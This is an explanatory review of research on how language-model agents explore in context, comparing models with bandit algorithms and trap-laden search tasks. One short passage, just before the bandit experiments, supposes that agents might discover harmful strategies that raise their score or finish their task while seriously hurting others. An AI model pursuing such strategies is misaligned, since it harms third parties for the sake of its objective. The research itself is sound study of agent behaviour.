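# How well language-model agents explore in context, and what weak exploration implies

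## What exploration means for an agent that learns from its prompt

A language model is a program that continues a text, called its prompt. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search query, a piece of code or a tool call. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next action. Exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal, even if another action looks better now. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far. An agent with a limited number of actions has to balance the two, because an action used for one is unavailable for the other.

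### How an agent learns without changing its weights

The software around the model, often called the harness, controls what the model sees. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes the usual cycle. At each step, the harness assembles a context from the standing instructions, the goal and a transcript of earlier steps. The model produces an action, the environment executes it and returns an observation, and the harness appends both to the transcript. Almost every agent framework copies each action into the transcript word for word, even if the action failed.

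The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any prompt, do not change during this cycle. The agent learns only "in context", from the text in its prompt. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) formalizes this. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the transcript so far, and the environment returns a result that depends on the transcript and that action. The weights stay fixed, so the agent's behavior can improve only because the transcript grows.

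An agent's own actions determine which evidence enters its prompt, whereas in the more familiar kind of in-context learning, a user puts worked examples into the prompt and the model picks up the pattern. A poor early choice by the agent therefore wastes a step and leaves the transcript without the evidence that might have corrected the mistake.

Wu and colleagues split any such learner into a state that summarizes the evidence, an update that revises the state after each result, and a decision rule that picks the next action. This split helps distinguish different causes of poor exploration. An agent may summarize its results incorrectly, or summarize them correctly and then choose poorly. In the same paper, they prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can imitate a very broad class of these learners to any desired accuracy over a fixed number of steps,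 without changing its weights. The class includes the standard exploration algorithms described below. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent good exploration, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces a model that explores well.

### The bandit task

Most of those experiments start from an old problem in statistics. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent does not know. In each round the agent picks one arm, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and does not see what the other arms would have given.

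The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time:

R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm the agent chose in round t. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, another pays 1 with probability 0.4, and both pay 0 otherwise. Each choice of the second arm adds 0.2 to regret, so a hundred add 20. The growth rate of regret matters most. If regret rises in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent is still choosing the worse arm at the same rate, whereas a slower rise means it is choosing that arm less often.

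The bandit task is appealing because it isolates exploration. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models on bandit tasks, lists three abilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalizing from data, exploring, and planning for long-term consequences. A basic bandit task requires almost no planning, because choosing an arm does not change the arms' later rewards.

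Real agent work only partly resembles a bandit task. *OLIVIA* (2026), a method for improving an agent's choices without retraining the underlying model, treats each step as a bandit choice because the agent gets feedback only on the action it took. But an action in a real task can also change what is possible next, as when an agent overwrites a file, and the feedback may be an error message without a score. Real options also have names and descriptions, which can help or mislead the agent. Failure on a bandit task is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an agent will struggle in harder settings.

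### Greedy, and how it gets stuck

The simplest rule, Greedy, tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the best average so far. It does no deliberate exploring after the first tries, and this can go wrong even with the two arms above.

On their first tries, the better arm gives no reward with probability 0.4, and the worse arm gives a reward with probability 0.4. Both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better arm then has an average of 0 and the worse arm an average of 1, so Greedy picks the worse arm again. The worse arm's average drifts down towards 0.4 but never reaches 0, because one success in n tries keeps it at 1/n or above. The better arm's average can't rise above 0 unless Greedy tries it again, so Greedy stays with the worse arm forever.

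Extra rounds do not repair this, because each one adds another 0.2 to regret. Averaged over all possible starts, this one unlucky start adds about 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 to regret per round, indefinitely.

Greedy's full risk of ending on the worse arm is larger than 0.16. With probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, neither arm gives a reward on its first try. If Greedy breaks ties at random, it then keeps trying both arms until one gives a reward, and stays with that arm for good. In 40% of these cases the worse arm gives a reward first, which adds 0.096 and brings the total to roughly one run in four. Some runs in which both arms give a reward at the start also end on the worse arm.

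Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a run a "suffix failure" if the agent never chooses the best arm again after some round. They simulated Greedy 1,000 times on a task with five arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4. In 48% of these runs, Greedy never picked the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds. They note that starting with more samples of each arm does not rule out such failures.

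A variant of Greedy can ignore an arm without ever trying it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every arm and isn't required to try each one first. The three arms in its example give a reward with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the algorithm starts with the worst arm and receives two rewards in a row, its estimate for that arm rises above 0.5, while the other two estimates stay at 0.5. The algorithm then keeps choosing the worst arm, because a true rate of 0.7 tends to keep the estimate above 0.5.

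Greedy works well on some tasks. If rewards contain no randomness, trying each arm once reveals the best one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) reviews other cases where Greedy does well, such as tasks with a very large number of nearly optimal arms and some tasks where the circumstances of each choice vary widely. But on ordinary bandit tasks with a handful of unrelated arms, according to the paper, Greedy typically has a positive probability of getting stuck.

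### Three rules that keep exploring

Epsilon-greedy makes the smallest change to Greedy. With a small probability ε it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm Greedy would. With two arms and ε = 0.1, it picks the neglected arm about once in twenty rounds, which is enough to correct an unlucky start eventually. But the random choices never stop, so long after the evidence is clear, the rule still picks the worse arm in about 5% of rounds, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 per round. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) show that regret can grow only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t. However, their proof requires the agent to know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up.

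UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", directs exploration at the arms about which the agent knows least. In the version by Auer and colleagues, UCB1, the agent tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of choices made so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as the agent tries an arm and slowly grows while the agent neglects it. In effect, the rule treats each arm as being about as good as the evidence still allows.

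The unlucky start that traps Greedy does not trap UCB1. After the first two tries, the better arm scores 0 + 1.18 and the worse arm 1 + 1.18, so UCB1 picks the worse arm, as Greedy would. Suppose the worse arm then pays every time. After six choices, five of them on the worse arm, the worse arm's score has fallen to 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, while the better arm's has risen to 0 + 1.89 = 1.89. UCB1 therefore returns to the better arm by the seventh choice.

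Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth that any generally reliable rule can achieve. The guarantee is weak over short periods. For the two arms in the example, their bound on regret after 1,000 rounds is about 277, yet an agent that chose the worse arm every time would have a regret of only 200. This matters for comparisons with language-model agents, which often get a hundred actions or fewer. UCB may well explore efficiently over so few rounds, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

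In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. After the unlucky start, the better arm has the distribution Beta(1, 2) and the worse arm has Beta(2, 1). The better arm then has a 1/6 chance (about 17%) of producing the higher draw and being picked again in the next round.

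An example from Russo and colleagues shows how Thompson sampling improves on epsilon-greedy. An agent has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent would choose the first arm and probably never learn whether the third is better. Epsilon-greedy would make as many random tries of the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, as of the third. Thompson sampling would choose the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so nearly all its exploration would go to the third arm, which could still turn out to be the best.

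On the five-arm task where Greedy failed in 48% of runs, Krishnamurthy and colleagues recorded suffix failures in 2% of runs for UCB (with a simpler bonus, √(1/n)) and 1% for Thompson sampling. Researchers can give a language model the same task and use these figures to judge whether its choices look more like those of Greedy or those of an algorithm that explores.

### Exploration within a run, across runs and during training

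The examples so far concern a single agent in a single run. A model can also find a new strategy across many separate runs or during training, and exploration works differently in each case.

Ten attempts within one run don't count as ten independent tries, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones in the transcript. This dependence can work against exploration. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on decisions where one particular tool call was bound to fail. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failing call was 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the transcript contained the call and its error message. These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect may be much weaker in large ones.

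Separate runs start from fresh transcripts, so one run can succeed where another got stuck. Two independent runs of Greedy would both have the unlucky start described above with probability 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.03. Extra runs don't help if the harness removes all randomness from the model's output and the environment behaves identically each time, because every run then repeats the same choices.

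An agent can also carry what it learns from one run to another while its weights stay fixed. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) distinguishes the history of one attempt, which ends with that attempt, from a persistent memory that the agent consults in later attempts. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored verdicts and corrections from earlier tasks in an external memory. With Mistral Large, its success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only look things up in a static collection, and the agent solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

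Shared memory, however, can spread bad luck as well as good lessons. Banihashem and colleagues study a long series of agents who each make a few choices, see the full record of their predecessors, and care only about their own results. Each agent has some reason to explore, because an early discovery can improve its own later choices. They prove that, for any fixed number of choices per agent, there is still a positive chance that the agents all stop trying the better arm after a limited number of tries. The proof assumes ideal statistical reasoning and a small penalty for each try, and language-model agents may fit neither assumption. The result is still a reason to distinguish a thousand independent runs from a thousand runs that read the same notes.

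During training, by contrast, a success can change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. A strategy that the model found by chance in a few attempts can become one that the finished model uses regularly, without having to rediscover it.

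What training reinforces depends on the scoring. Wu and colleagues trained models on small tool-choice problems, rewarding either the final outcome or individual steps, and obtained different decision rules. They also prove that a model that maximizes step-by-step rewards is sure to maximize the final outcome only if, at every point, those rewards favor only actions that lead to the best outcome. A score based only on the latest result can break this condition by leaving out earlier evidence. Their experiments show that rewards shape how a model gathers information, but they do not measure how widely a large commercial training run explores.

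A bandit experiment on a finished model therefore measures exploration within a run, but not across many runs or during training. A model that does badly on such a test might still find a rare strategy somewhere in a million runs, or apply one that its training had already reinforced.

Some strategies an agent could find in any of these ways are harmful, meaning they help it complete its task or raise its score but seriously hurt others. Weak exploration might make agents less likely to find these strategies, only delay the discovery, or create risks of its own.

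## Bandit experiments

When a language model and UCB play the same bandit task, a large difference in results must come from how the model gathers or interprets evidence. Researchers can simulate UCB and Greedy thousands of times with very little compute, so the benchmark results are precise even when the language model's results, which come from far fewer runs, are not.

### The 2024 experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

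Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. None of these is a reasoning model, a later kind that works through a long chain of thought before answering. The main task was the five-arm bandit on which Greedy often gets stuck. It had a gap of 0.2 between the best arm and the others, and lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the model received a description of the task and the history so far, then chose an arm.

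Because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behavior, the researchers varied five features:

- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The prompt either described the task neutrally or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary giving each arm's number of tries and average reward.
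- The model either named one arm or gave a probability for each arm, from which the software then drew.
- The model either answered at once or first reasoned in writing.

These choices make 32 prompts. Most of the choices reflect a guess about what might be going wrong. A summary should help a model that makes arithmetic errors over a long list, and asking for probabilities should help one that knows a good mix of arms but can't randomize. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

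Each run takes one query per round, and GPT-4 was slow and expensive at the time, so the main GPT-4 results cover ten representative configurations with ten runs each. The GPT-3.5 results cover 48 configurations with 20 runs each.

### Why the researchers counted failures instead of reward

With so few runs, total reward is a poor measure of exploration. In the simulations, UCB's median total was about 51 rewards in 100 rounds and Greedy's was about 48. Luck alone typically changes a single run's total by about five in either direction. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a median of nearly 53, above UCB, even though it lost track of the best arm in half its runs.

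The median doesn't show this because the runs fell into two groups. In some, GPT-4 found the best arm almost immediately and stayed with it, which earns more than continuing to test the other arms, as UCB does. In others, it hardly ever chose the best arm. Over 100 rounds, the gains from the lucky runs roughly offset the losses from the unlucky ones, but they would not in a longer game.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures by checking the second half of each run. A model that picks arms at random forever would do well on that measure alone, so they also measured the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm. With five arms, this share can't exceed 20%. Under a good algorithm, it starts near that level and falls as the algorithm drops the poor arms. If the share stays high, the run is a "uniform-like failure", in which the agent keeps trying every arm and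 never uses what it has learned.

### What GPT-4 did with each prompt

The table gives Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the five-arm task over 100 rounds. The basic prompt uses buttons, neutral wording and a raw history, and has GPT-4 name a single arm without reasoning. "Best-looking arm" means the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Player | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds on the least-chosen arm | Rounds on the best-looking arm |
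|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 6% | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 4% | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 1% | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 1% | 46% |
| Basic, giving probabilities | 0% | 8% | 45% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 50% | 2% | 78% |
| Basic, with summary | 60% | 1% | 99% |
| Basic, with hint | 70% | 1% | 59% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 2% | 93% |
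| The same, temperature 1 | 20% | 4% | 88% |
| The same, giving probabilities | 0% | 10% | 49% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 7% | 69% |

Ten runs are enough to distinguish the basic prompt from UCB. If GPT-4 failed as rarely as UCB does, the probability of five or more failures in ten runs would be below one in a million. They are too few to rank the prompts, since the gap between 50% and 70% is two runs. The researchers also tested the basic prompt in 20 runs of 500 rounds each. GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of these runs, and its reward fell well below UCB's.

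GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed about as often as Greedy, but it chose the best-looking arm in only 52% of rounds and tended to stay with one arm for several rounds at a time. Adding the summary raised that share to 99%, so GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like Greedy, and it still had suffix failures in six of ten runs. The summary seems to have corrected how GPT-4 interpreted its results without making it explore.

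Asking GPT-4 for probabilities removed the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures. In a longer test, two such prompts were each run 20 times for 200 rounds. The least-chosen arm's share of choices did not fall over time, and GPT-4 earned much less than the standard algorithms.

Only one configuration avoided both kinds of failure. It combined the hint, the summary and written reasoning, and its prompt ended with a reminder to reason, because GPT-4 did not reliably write out its reasoning otherwise. Over 200 rounds, this configuration had suffix failures in one of 40 runs (3%), compared with five of 40 (12%) for the same prompt with a raw history instead of the summary. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The configuration's median total reward was about 102, against 104 for Greedy. The case for calling it a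 success rests on its choices, which moved slowly towards the best arm in almost every run, much as Thompson sampling's do.

GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse than both. On an easier task, with four arms and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts. But with those prompts it behaved much like the Greedy algorithm, so a good score on an easy bandit task is weak evidence of exploration.

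Testing single decisions, by showing a model a ready-made history and asking for one choice, would take far less compute than complete runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 but found the results hard to interpret, because even the standard algorithms behaved differently depending on how the histories were generated. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of histories generated by random choices, but in only 9% of those generated by UCB itself. Exploration failures were clear only in complete runs.

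### Separating the reading of evidence from the gathering of it

A model can choose the wrong arm because it never collected the right evidence or because it misread the evidence it had. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation alone, they gave models a history in which each of five arms had been tried equally often, and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and did worse as the history grew longer or the top two averages came closer together. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, made no mistakes at any length or gap. At least part of the 2024 failure with raw histories therefore came from misreading the history, a problem that has since disappeared on simple tasks.

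The weakness persists on tasks where the best arm depends on circumstances. In another test, the model saw two numbers, and each of two buttons gave a reward that depended on them. Models from the GPT-5 family generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat a linear regression, a standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. The regression had an advantage because the rewards did follow straight lines. Harris and Slivkins then built a version that described situations, such as items in a room, and used rewards that did not follow straight lines. The regression chose correctly only about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse in every setup.

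Letting a model run code helped on the numerical task, where GPT-4 with a code interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2. However, the cost of the experiment rose from a few dollars to about $70, and its duration rose from under five minutes to more than six hours. On the task with described situations, GPT-4o with a code interpreter performed worst of all the setups.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in one game, played by language models and people. Each of four buttons shows red or green when tested. One shows red with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the player gives up no reward by testing a button.

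This design measures a player's losses from poor sampling and poor inference separately. The researchers calculate how often a perfect reasoner would answer correctly from the player's own tests. The loss from poor sampling is how far this rate falls below that of the best possible strategy, which succeeds in 67.8% of games. The loss from poor inference is how far the player's actual success rate falls below the perfect reasoner's. The 46 people who completed the study succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models, such as GPT-5-mini, did about as well.

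Reasoning helped models far more with inference than with sampling. Across eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut the loss from poor inference by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0. Several models at high effort matched or beat people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition.

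GPT-5's exploration depended heavily on its reasoning effort setting. At low effort, it chose which buttons to test almost without regard to the evidence. Even late in long games, the button it tested had only about a 25% chance of being the biased one, no better than a random pick. At high effort, that chance was 61%.

The best strategy in this game is to keep testing whichever available button is currently the most likely suspect, so a player loses by spreading tests too widely. Guiomar and colleagues provide good evidence that models gather information inefficiently, but their result does not show models settling too early, which is the error that causes suffix failures.

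### Early commitment with two options

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested early commitment with a simpler experiment, which included a reasoning model, in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* They asked a model to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers over 30 runs of 50 rounds each. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with 0.5. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at a temperature of 1.2, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 at their default settings.

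UCB gave most of its questions to the better peer but kept checking the other. All three models tended towards extremes, sending peer A almost every question in some runs and almost none in others. In many runs, a model settled on the worse peer within the first few rounds and stayed there. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled on one peer after little testing.

The prompt in this experiment resembled the one that worked for GPT-4 in 2024. It included a summary of each peer's record, a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored, and an instruction to reason carefully. GPT-4 still committed early, which suggests the earlier success depended on details of the task or the wording.

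The two peers are also hard to tell apart. After 25 questions to each, the worse one would still have the better record about one time in five. Sending all 50 questions to the worse peer yields only five fewer correct answers on average than sending them all to the better one. A run that ends on the worse peer is therefore not clearly an error, and the stronger evidence of weak exploration is how little the agent tested the peers before committing to one. Choi and colleagues also found the same extremes when both peers were equally good, where committing early doesn't reduce the expected number of correct answers.

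Qwen's poor choices are harder to justify in other versions of the task. When peer A answered correctly with probability 0.1 and peer B with probability 0.5, Qwen still frequently asked peer A nearly all its questions. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen favored the worse peer over the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than chance. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this to 23%, and supplying the calculated UCB scores reduced it to zero. Qwen could therefore act on a measure of uncertainty that it did not reliably calculate itself.

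Choi and colleagues describe insufficient exploration as a fundamental limitation of current models, not a matter of capability. Their evidence for that claim is thin, since they tested only three models and GPT-5 did somewhat better than the other two. GPT-5 was also the newest model they tested, and the newest that Harris and Slivkins tested was GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how flagship models from the second half of 2026 would do on these tasks.

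Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran many more games, but limited DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to single-token answers (roughly one short word), so the models could not reason in writing. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. In one condition, both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose a single arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and switched arms after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. People in an earlier study divided their choices much more evenly.

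The same rigidity could be mistaken for skill when one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. At a temperature of 0, the models picked the better arm in at least 95% of rounds, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 earned 73 and 74 rewards of an expected maximum of 75. But the better arm was labeled X, and the models almost always tried X first. A fairer test would have swapped the labels in half of the runs.

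Raising the temperature did not produce useful exploration. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5 switched arms after about half of its unrewarded choices, and its total fell from 74 to 50. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 remained rigid. The added randomness made Gemini leave good arms as well as bad ones, whereas UCB directs extra tries to the arms with the least evidence.

### Longer games and human players

Psychologists similarly distinguish random exploration, in which a person's choices are noisy, from directed exploration, in which the person picks an option because it is uncertain. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to compare models with people on two established tasks. They tested three models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models (o3-mini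 at low and high effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on, and DeepSeek-R1 in its only mode).

People, models and algorithms all did well on the first task, which had two fixed arms and ten rounds. The differences in their regret came to roughly one poor choice. The task could hardly have separated them, because the two arms typically differed by about 11 points while the noise in each reward was only about 3, so trying each arm once was usually enough to identify the better one.

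The researchers then extended the two-arm task to 300 rounds for the models. The reasoning modes came close to UCB's regret without a hint to explore or special training. This is the most favorable result for reasoning models in these experiments, but the two arms were easy to tell apart, so it is little evidence of how the models would do with five arms that are hard to tell apart.

The other task had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so a player had to keep checking arms that had once looked poor. The 31 human players had the lowest regret, and models without reasoning accumulated regret much faster. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the standard algorithms, but the versions of those algorithms tested are designed for arms that do not change. Even the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration on this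 task. Each model played only 15 games, so small differences between models mean little.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the type of exploration by fitting statistical models to the choices, and the result can depend on which statistical model they used. In one fit, o3-mini at high effort explored uncertain arms more than people did on the two-arm task. In another, o3-mini was the only language model that committed too early. The regret figures are more reliable because they don't depend on this modeling.

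### When there are too many options to try

Experiments with two or five unlabeled arms leave out much of what an agent faces in practice. An agent looking for a bug or a research idea has thousands of possible actions and can try only a few, but it knows something about them in advance. With 1,682 films as arms and only 1,000 rounds, UCB1 cannot even complete its first step, which is to try every arm once.

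Harris and Slivkins used a film recommendation task to test exploration alone. A language model, either Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5 (neither is a reasoning model), proposed a short list of films for a user. The bandit algorithm UCB1 then ran for 1,000 rounds to find the best films on the list, with rewards based on the user's ratings. The average total reward, out of a possible 1,000, was 735 with ten films from Mistral-7B, 672 with ten from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. With 19 films from Mistral-7B, the total fell to 675, perhaps because UCB1 had to spend more rounds testing weaker suggestions.

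GPT-4o did similarly well at proposing titles for research papers from their abstracts. Its titles scored much closer to the real ones than those a standard retrieval method picked from other papers. This is a fairly easy test, since an abstract usually contains most of what its title says.

These results concern a different part of exploration from the button tasks. The models used their knowledge to choose which options to try, and UCB1 determined how often to try each one. If the models had also controlled how often to try each option, they might well have settled on one too early. Prior knowledge can also mislead, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the names of options bias how models explore them. In that study's preliminary tests, two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful, while Qwen3-14B behaved much like Qwen3-32B.

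*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory with many candidates and noisy measurements. An agent with a fixed budget of measurements must choose between testing a new candidate and re-testing a promising one, since a single high reading may be luck. Karim and Keon tested five language models without tools, on generated data and on scrambled data from two real proteins. On the generated data, every model's final pick was worse than that of a basic scripted strategy. One model re-tested too little and relied on single readings. Replaying its campaigns with a final round of re-tests for its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. This model's problem was close to the opposite of a suffix failure, because it kept moving on to new candidates when it should have been checking the ones it had.

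## Search tasks with a limited number of steps

In a bandit task, every round can give a reward, so an agent that commits to one action early still collects rewards. In many real tasks, such as finding the cause of a bug or the right document, only the best thing the agent has found by the end counts, so repeating a good action adds nothing. The agent has a fixed interaction budget, the number of actions or queries it may use, and has to decide how to spread it over a space too large to cover.

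### Three searches with built-in traps

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, designed three tasks in which an easy early find can distract a model from a much better one. The same query always returns the same answer, so an unlucky draw can't mislead a model as it can mislead Greedy. The score is the best value the model found divided by the highest possible value, so exploring uses up queries but doesn't otherwise lower the score.

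In the hill task, the model searches for the highest point of a hidden curve. It chooses a number between 0 and 10 and receives the curve's height at that point. The main version has seven broad hills with heights from 1 to 5 and one narrow hill, the "needle", with a height of 20. A model that climbs the highest broad hill and stays there scores about 0.25. The prompt includes a warning that the curve may have many local peaks.

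In the tree task, the model is given the layout of a branching tree but not the values of its nodes, and it can query only nodes next to ones already revealed. The start connects to six nodes, each with five long branches. Three of the six lead into traps. The first node on a trap route is worth 2, the next six add 1 each, and after that the value rises by 1 only every fourth node. The first node on a good route is worth 1, but each later node adds 4, up to a maximum of 45.

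The trap therefore looks better for only one step. At the second node, a good route is already worth 5 and a trap route 3. An agent could query all six first nodes and one node below each, then follow a good branch to its end, in 22 queries. The smallest budget in the experiment was 36. An agent that uses all 36 queries going down one trap branch ends with a value of about 15, for a score of 0.33.

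In the logic task, the model sets 15 switches on or off and is told how many of 120 hidden conditions its setting meets. Eighty of the conditions are identical and are met only when four particular switches are all set correctly. The other 40 depend only on the remaining 11 switches. A model can make steady progress on those 40 by changing a switch or two at a time, but that progress gives it no information about the four switches that determine two thirds of the score. A random setting has a 1/16 chance of getting all four right.

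For comparison, the researchers wrote a baseline of a few lines of code for each task:

- On the hill task, it spends 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the range, and the rest close to the best point so far.
- On the tree task, it picks available nodes at random, favoring those whose parent has a high value.
- On the logic task, it spends half its queries on random settings, then flips one switch at a time in the best setting so far. With a budget of 36, the 18 random settings alone have about a 69% chance of getting the four switches right.

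### What the models scored

The table shows average scores over at least 40 runs for some of the models that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested. "Minimal" and "medium" are reasoning effort settings. Qwen3-4B is a small open model without a reasoning mode.

| Task and number of queries | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini, minimal | GPT-5-mini, medium | GPT-5, minimal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, 36 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
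| Hill, 48 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Tree, 36 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Tree, 48 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Tree, 60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Logic, 36 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Logic, 48 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 scored below the baseline in all seven settings. On the hill task, the gap at 36 queries was modest. A run that misses the needle scores at most about 0.25, so GPT-5's average score of 0.85 means it found the needle in at least roughly 80% of runs, compared with at least 92% for the baseline. The gap was much larger on the tree task, even though briefly exploring each route would have exposed the traps. Qwen3-4B, a far weaker model in general, did better than GPT-5 on the tree task.

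The researchers traced individual runs of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, to see how it failed. In a typical hill run, the first six queries covered the range and the other 42 clustered around local peaks. On the tree, the model followed almost any branch it entered to the end, regardless of the values along it. On the logic task, it changed only a few switches at a time. In some runs, it found a high score and then submitted the same setting repeatedly until the budget ran out. The traces clearly show that the model committed early, but GPT-5 may have failed differently.

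The size of the gap also depends heavily on the puzzle. On a second hill, with the needle in another place, GPT-5 scored 0.41 with 36 queries, while the baseline scored 0.88. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved from 0.36 on the first hill to 0.83 on the second. A model that usually starts with the same few numbers could do well or badly depending on where the needle is. JafariRaviz and colleagues also ran 50 random versions of each task, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, which generally scored below the baselines.

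The baselines had an advantage because the same people designed them and the traps in the tasks. Spending 80% of the budget on broad search suits a curve with one narrow peak, but would waste queries on a smooth curve with a single wide hill. Still, the models were given the budget, the goal and the general form of each task, and spreading out the early queries is a natural response to a warning about local peaks.

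### Reasoning effort and extra queries

GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort, so its scores reflect little reasoning beyond the short reason it wrote with each query. In the button-testing game of Guiomar and colleagues, GPT-5 chose its tests almost blindly at low effort and far more sensibly at high effort. More effort might similarly improve its scores on the hill, tree and logic tasks, but JafariRaviz and colleagues did not run GPT-5 at a higher setting.

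Medium reasoning effort did not reliably help three smaller models. With 36 queries, it lowered the score in seven of nine comparisons. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.85 to 0.61 on the hill task, and Qwen3-8B fell from 0.71 to 0.30, though the researchers cut off Qwen's reasoning after 2,048 tokens per message. More reasoning before each query evidently doesn't guarantee a wider search. A model may use the extra reasoning to justify another query near the best point so far.

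Extra queries helped less than they should have. When the budget on the hill task rose from 36 to 48 queries, three of the ten model configurations improved, six got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5's drop from 0.85 to 0.72 could be largely chance, since each figure comes from only 50 runs, but a searcher that used its extra queries well would have improved. In a longer comparison over many budgets, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini improved much more slowly with extra queries than the baselines did.

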